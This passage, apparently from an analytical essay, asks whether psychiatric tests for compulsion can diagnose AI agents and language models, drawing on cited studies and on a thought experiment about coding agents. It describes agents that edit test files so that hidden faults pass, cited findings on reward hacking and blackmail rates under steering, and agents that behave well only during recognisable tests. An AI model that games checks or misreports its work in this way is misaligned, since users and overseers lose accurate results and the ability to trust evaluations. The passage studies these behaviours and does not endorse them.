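The coins narrowed behaviour more than the letters did. Sonnet 3.7 moved in and out of the best-paid room without reading, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. In one session, Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 and wrote that it was "compulsively returning" to the room. A model that sees a growing score may treat it as the point of the game, so this wording is not evidence of compulsion. Telling the models that the coins were worthless would test that explanation. In another session, Opus 4 wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins and then stayed in the hallway, which is closer to control than to loss of control.

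Testing how valuable an alternative must be before a subject gives up a reward also requires evidence that the subject is pursuing that reward. Tagliabue and colleagues tried to measure the value of pain relief to a model this way, but could not because the model's choices did not follow relief.

Narrowing has a clear analogue in reinforcement learning agents that have several sources of reward and can detect when a reward becomes harder or easier to get. Researchers can calculate when such an agent should switch sources and whether it gives up a larger reward for a smaller one. The criterion doesn't apply to an agent with only one source of reward, because it has no alternative to neglect. The analogue is only partial for language models. Researchers can use a model's choices and indifference points to measure how much it prefers one option to another, but not how important the neglected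 option is. Criterion 7 also assumes that there are activities to give up, whereas a language model usually spends its time on whatever its users ask.

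## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

A person who spends most of the week drinking and has given up football meets two of the DSM-5's eleven criteria, which is enough for a diagnosis. An agent that has dropped every activity except the one that brings the most reward meets machine versions of the same two criteria, although it may only be doing what it was trained to do. Adding up positive results is therefore justified only if the tests detect a single condition, and that condition is compulsion rather than something else that makes behaviour persist.

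### Two thousand ways to qualify

Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*, give a formula for the number of symptom profiles that a diagnostic rule allows. If a diagnosis requires at least K of N criteria, the number is

S(N, K) = Σ N! / (k!(N − k)!), summed over k from K to N

A substance use disorder diagnosis requires at least two of eleven criteria. The criteria can combine in 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways, and 2,036 of these qualify after excluding the one with no criteria and the 11 with only one. Generalised anxiety disorder requires at least three of six symptoms, which allows only 42 qualifying combinations. Five people could all qualify for a substance use disorder without any two of them sharing a criterion.

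The formula overstates the variety among patients because it counts very rare profiles the same as common ones. Nunes and colleagues cite a survey in which people with major depression had 137 different profiles. The distribution of those profiles had an entropy of 3.9 bits, which corresponds to about 15 equally common profiles.

Adding up the criteria makes sense for people because large studies found that they track a single condition. The three criteria for addiction-like behaviour in rats also tend to occur in the same animals. Nobody has shown that the criteria occur together in machines, and existing agents suggest that a machine can easily meet some without meeting others. A homeostatic agent can develop tolerance and withdrawal while its value estimates remain accurate. Redish's agent overvalues its drug more and more, but in its standard form it develops neither tolerance nor withdrawal.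 A designer can add each feature to a program separately, so two positive tests in one agent may be unrelated.

### Agreement between tests

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether several tests measure the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring more than one trait by more than one method and comparing all the correlations. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, tests of the same trait should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than with tests of different traits (discriminant validity).

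Suppose a researcher trains 200 maze agents with different random seeds and measures each agent's compulsion for the bonus tile in two ways: how far it persists beyond the break-even penalty, and how much extra retraining it needs to stop. The researcher then uses the same two methods to measure how slowly each agent changes its behaviour on unrelated tiles. If the two compulsion measures correlate at 0.6, and neither correlates with general slowness above 0.1, the tests share something specific to the bonus tile. If persistence under a penalty instead correlates at 0.6 with slowness under a penalty on unrelated tiles, and at 0.1 with the retraining measure, the scores mainly reflect how well agents respond to penalties.

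Questionnaires given to language models often fail this kind of check. Many questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I worry a lot" should disagree with "I am usually calm". *GYROval* (2026) reports a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Correlations between scores on ordinary and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models, because models that agreed with an item also tended to agree with its opposite. This response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people. A model's reports of craving, tolerance and failed attempts to stop could therefore agree with one another only because the model tends to say yes.

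There are also few language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses Campbell and Fiske's design with 25 models. In a sample of this size, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.69. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so 25 models may provide less evidence than 25 unrelated individuals would.

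### Harm and dysfunction

Even when the tests agree, they may be detecting something other than a disorder, such as a strong preference. The philosopher and psychiatric researcher Jerome Wakefield proposed that a condition is a disorder only if it is a harmful dysfunction. According to *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*, he treats harm as a value judgement based on the standards of the person's culture, and dysfunction as a matter of fact. A dysfunction occurs when an internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do.

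Wakefield and Schmitz (2014), in *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, applied this idea to two American surveys. For a diagnosis, they required at least one sign of harm and at least one of dysfunction, such as withdrawal symptoms or an inability to stop. The surveys' original criteria gave lifetime rates of 15 and 25 per cent among people aged 18 to 54. The new rule reduced these to 6 and 6.8 per cent. An approximation of the DSM-5 rule gave 19.5 per cent in the second survey.

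The disorder had lasted longer in people who met the new rule (12.1 years on average, compared with 9.1 under the DSM-5 rule), and more of them had attended self-help groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous (45 per cent, compared with 23 per cent). Almost any stricter rule would select more severe cases, so these differences may not be due to the distinction between harm and dysfunction.

Wakefield and Schmitz's way of sorting the criteria is more useful for machines. They counted tolerance as neither harm nor dysfunction, and they left out drinking more than intended because social pressure or the alcohol itself can cause it. They did not count continuing despite known harm as dysfunction either. They point out that chimpanzees will accept electric shocks for a chance to look out of a window, yet nobody considers them addicted to curiosity. Their use of withdrawal as a sign of dysfunction is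 less convincing for machines, since a homeostatic agent can go into withdrawal because its internal level adapts as designed.

Programs are not products of natural selection, so dysfunction needs a definition that does not depend on it. Training and the designer's intention are possible substitutes, but both give implausible results. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, so by that standard no rewarded behaviour could be a dysfunction, including the coding agent's edits to test files. If the designer's intention were the standard, every badly chosen reward would count as a disorder, and Redish's addicted agent would count as healthy because Redish meant to build an addict.

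We can better judge dysfunction by asking what each component must do for the agent to learn and choose well. A learning rule must bring value estimates into line with the rewards the agent receives. The floor in Redish's rule prevents this, so the agent has a dysfunction even though a programmer put the floor there, just as a mouse bred to have seizures still has epilepsy. The dysfunction does harm only when a better reward is available. In Prasad's agents, every component works, and the harm comes from the reward the designer chose.

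The psychiatrist Allen Frances made a similar argument about people when he opposed the DSM-5's approach to behavioural addiction. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* recounts his view that repeated, harmful pleasure-seeking is part of human nature because brains evolved when most lives were short. Similarly, an agent with steep discounting is designed to favour immediate rewards.

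Nobody can yet list the components of a large language model and say what each one is for, so researchers have to infer dysfunction from behaviour, as clinicians do. Answer thrashing is a plausible case of dysfunction, because a model's reasoning should determine its final answer, and in Anthropic's example it did not.

### Five agents with the same habit

Imagine five coding agents, all of them language models, that edit the test files in nine out of ten tasks. They do so for different reasons:

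- The maximiser edits the tests because training rewarded passing them, and it competently pursues a pass.
- The ignorant agent believes the tests are out of date and does not know that its edits hide faults from the user.
- The looping agent made one edit early in a long session, and each repetition in its context makes another more likely.
- The actor has a prompt about an engineer who is addicted to editing tests, and it plays that part.
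- The compulsive agent knows that the edits do harm and gain nothing, rejects them when asked, and makes them anyway.

A researcher can copy each session and run a separate test on each copy. One test also requires a matched file, such as a settings file that the agent has edited just as often for the same reward.

| Test | Maximiser | Ignorant agent | Looping agent | Actor | Compulsive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
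| Explain that the edits hide faults | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Show that the edits no longer earn anything | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Start a new session without a role, with edits rewarded as before | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Apply the same rule and rewards to the matched file | Treats both alike | Treats both alike | Treats both alike | Edits only the tests | Edits only the tests |
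| Ask in advance whether it should make worthless edits | Says no and stops | Says no and stops | Says no but continues | Says no but continues | Says no but continues |
| Results that suggest compulsion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A threshold of two positive tests would diagnose four of the five agents. A threshold of four would still diagnose the actor, which tests positive on most of them because it behaves like an addict in a story, who ignores warnings, has one particular weakness and breaks resolutions.

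The pattern of results is more informative than the total. Making the edits worthless stops the maximiser and the ignorant agent, while a new session without a role stops the looping agent and the actor. Only the compulsive agent continues in both tests.

Tests can give wrong results, so two may not be enough. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents with this habit are maximisers and 5 are compulsive, and that each test gives the expected result 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. About 6 maximisers will wrongly appear to continue after the edits become worthless. The new-session test excludes few of these, because maximisers are supposed to continue there, so about 5 maximisers pass both tests, compared with about 4 compulsive agents. Adding the matched-file test reduces the expected numbers to about 0.5 maximisers and 3.6 compulsive agents.

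The matched file also rules out an agent that ignores every notice, because that agent would keep editing both files. The definition of compulsion requires that the edits conflict with the agent's own judgement, and the question asked in advance provides evidence of this conflict.

Some real cases resemble one of the five. Prasad's agents on the drug tile are maximisers, and most of the persistent players in the planet game were ignorant of what caused the attacks. Claude Mythos Preview's 847 attempts to get round a faulty tool may have been a loop. Answer thrashing comes closest to the compulsive agent, but researchers would still need the devaluation test and a matched problem to confirm the diagnosis.

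### What the diagnosis applies to

Clinicians diagnose a person, who must meet the criteria within the same twelve months. With a language model, the diagnosis could apply to one conversation, to a persona (the character the model presents), to a training checkpoint (a saved version of the model), or to the weights in general. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that human anxiety presupposes a persistent self, which nobody has established for current language models. Any diagnosis that assumes one continuous patient has the same problem.

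Researchers can find the right unit by changing one thing at a time:

| What removes the behaviour | What the diagnosis applies to |
|---|---|
| A new conversation with the same instructions | The conversation |
| A different role, in new conversations | The persona |
| An earlier checkpoint, but no change of role or conversation | The weights from a later checkpoint onwards |

A checkpoint is the model's weights at one moment, so the last row also shows when the problem began. If an agent starts compulsively editing tests between two checkpoints, developers can look for the cause in that stretch of training. A diagnosis of one version may not apply to the next. For example, Jhaveri and colleagues cite a study in which a small amount of further training removed the distress that Gemma models expressed when users rejected their answers.

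Personas are harder to separate from conversations because a persona can change without any instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite evidence that models drift from their usual persona in long dialogues and comply more readily with harmful requests the further they drift. A researcher who tests only fresh conversations would miss a problem that appears after 50 turns, and one who tests a single long conversation could mistake drift for a lasting trait.

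Even if a model thrashes between answers in only one of 10,000 transcripts, the tendency to do so is in the weights, although each episode belongs to a single conversation. A diagnosis of the weights should therefore require a stated rate across many separate conversations and several roles, instead of symptoms within twelve months.

### Looking beneath the text

Language models can imitate descriptions of mental disorders, so disordered text is weak evidence of anything beyond imitation. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pattern in the models' activations. It starts from the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms form a disorder by causing one another. Guilt may lower a person's mood, low mood may lead to hopelessness, and hopelessness may deepen the guilt. If addiction works this way, its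 criteria could occur together without a common underlying cause.

The researchers trained a tool to detect and steer 12 symptoms of depression and mania in 12 models. Each model answered the same 30 questions about these symptoms over 50 rounds. For each question, it saw its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. Steering a single symptom during the first 25 rounds also raised related symptoms, and many of them stayed high after the steering stopped. Depressive symptoms mostly raised other depressive symptoms, and likewise for manic symptoms.

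This persistence still depended on text, because the previous answers were the only link between rounds. A model that continues gloomy answers in the same tone would produce a similar result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues consider this explanation less consistent with another experiment, in which they activated either one symptom or several and then instructed the model to respond normally. After they controlled for the strength of activation, models followed the instruction less fully when several symptoms were active. The researchers argue that a single symptom should have been harder to correct if models were merely keeping their text coherent. In most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, a single symptom was harder to correct.

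Larger models corrected themselves better overall, but the extra resistance from having several active symptoms grew with model size. This is the study's best evidence that symptoms sustain one another. The models could still be role-playing, since several symptoms may define a character more clearly than one, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out every alternative. They also did not study compulsion. A similar experiment could directly test whether the criteria for compulsion form one condition by steering a feature for craving and checking whether features for chasing losses and concealment also become more active.

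In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) changed the weights instead. They gave copies of two models 1,000 everyday situations, each with four numbered responses, and trained them to output only the number of a depressed response. They trained other copies to choose suspicious or healthy responses. The copies then completed sentences that were not in the training data. After "I feel", the healthy version of Llama 3 gave the word "grateful" a probability of 40 per cent. The depressed version's most likely words included "tired" (8 per cent) and "sad" (5 per cent).

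To test whether the effect was specific, Milano and Marocco trained two more versions of Qwen 2.5, one to choose at random and one to choose negative responses without reference to any disorder. The table shows the average probability that each version gave to disordered answers on questionnaires for depression and paranoia.

| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
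| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The difference between the depressed and paranoid versions is evidence of discriminant validity, because a general tendency to choose severe answers would have raised both scores. On the depression questionnaire, however, the generally negative version scored almost as high as the depressed one, and their confidence intervals overlap, so a researcher who used only that questionnaire could not have told them apart.

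Researchers could use the same design to study compulsion. They could train a model to continue one harmful activity, then check whether it also became secretive or neglected other tasks, and compare it with a generally reckless model.

The results also bear on whether the model is only playing a character. When Milano and Marocco told the original Qwen model to act paranoid, it mixed suspicious statements with reminders that it was an AI, whereas the trained version gave paranoid answers without the reminders. This places the pattern in the weights, although training may have taught the model a character that it now plays by default. The study does not show a dysfunction, because the models learned to make the choices that training rewarded. Some of the responses they chose between also described feelings, such as a guest's fear of bringing everyone down, so the models did not learn from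 actions alone.

Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests for whether a model has a state that explains its behaviour. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour in other settings, and a version of the model trained to have a different state should still differ when given the same conversation history. They apply these tests to functional welfare, meaning welfare-like behaviour that varies with the model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals.

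Gemma 3 27B only partly passed the first two. Repeated rejection moved every measure towards distress, but which situation had the largest effect depended on the measure. Compared with matched control conversations, an outside judge model's frustration ratings rose most when users rejected answers to everyday requests, while Gemma's own reports of negative feelings rose most when a user kept changing the requirements. In new scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour was 65 per cent after seven rejections, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted which replies would break the rules, but the judge's ratings did not. Rejection did not impair error correction in arithmetic, and steering the model towards desperation did not increase misbehaviour.

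The third test gave a clearer result. Jhaveri and colleagues trained copies of Gemma on its own solutions to maths problems, and most copies also practised finding errors. They then gave the copies and the original identical histories of rejection. One copy, trained on neutrally worded solutions, misbehaved 16 percentage points less often than the original. The visible text was the same, so the difference came from the weights. But the improvement was mostly general, because the copies also misbehaved less after neutral histories.

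The third test would also help to locate a compulsion. Researchers could give two checkpoints the same record of a hundred worthless edits. If only the later checkpoint continued editing, the record alone could not explain its behaviour.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite sceptics who object that developers can train a model to score well on any measure of welfare, and that no outside event shows when the measure is wrong. This objection is weaker against tests of compulsion that count changed files or lost points, because those counts do not depend on how a model describes itself. Developers could still train an agent to behave well only during recognisable tests, so the evidence has to include the files it changes in ordinary use.

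### Whether psychiatric terms are needed

Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, argue that psychiatry has something to offer engineers. Brains and machines both have to make decisions with incomplete knowledge and limited computation, so both rely on shortcuts that can fail. The authors distinguish three faults:

- Solving the wrong problem, when an agent pursues an objective that leads to harm.
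- Being adapted to the wrong environment. A child who grows up with unreliable adults may learn to take every treat at once, and may then never wait long enough to discover that other adults keep their promises.
- Finding the wrong solution, when the objective is right but the agent's calculations fall short.

Researchers have imagined a version of the DSM for computers, with some entries that have no human equivalent. For example, an automated trading program may shut down when uncertainty rises and so make a market crash worse.

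One objection is that a badly specified reward explains all this without psychiatry. An agent does what training rewarded, so if its behaviour is harmful, the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Calling the agent an addict adds nothing to this explanation and may suggest feelings that nobody has shown it to have. The objection is correct about the maximiser, Prasad's agents and the first fault on Schulz and Dayan's list, which amounts to reward misspecification.

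A mistaken reward does not explain every case. Redish's agent chooses a smaller reward over larger ones, so correcting the size of its rewards would not repair the learning rule. The ignorant agent may have had a good reward but too little experience of the harm. In answer thrashing, a mistaken reward explains why 48 became a likely answer, but not why the model kept writing it after its reasoning had rejected it.

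Jhaveri and colleagues argue more broadly against explaining misbehaviour by goals alone. They cite an experiment in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent and of reward hacking from 5 to 70 per cent. In their view, the steering changed neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation. But artificial steering may produce states that never occur in ordinary use, and their own weaker steering had no such effect on Gemma.

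These exceptions show that the reward is not the only possible cause, but engineers can describe the other causes in engineering terms, such as a biased update, too little exploration or a repetition loop. Psychiatric terms such as "compulsion" are also disputed within psychiatry, and applying them to machines brings in the same disputes. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, argues against treating addiction as pure compulsion, because many people recover without treatment and people with addictions still respond to the size, delay and effort of alternative rewards.

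The borrowed tests are easier to defend than the borrowed names because outcome devaluation and the comparison with a matched reward separate causes that look identical in a count of edits, and each cause needs a different repair. Schulz and Dayan similarly match treatments to faults, for example by giving an agent new experience when it has learned the wrong expectations. Developers can correct the maximiser's reward, show the ignorant agent what its edits do, restart the looping agent's session and remove the actor's role. None of these repairs would stop the compulsive agent, so developers would have to retrain its response to the test files, then check the matched file to make sure the retraining had not just made it reluctant to edit anything.
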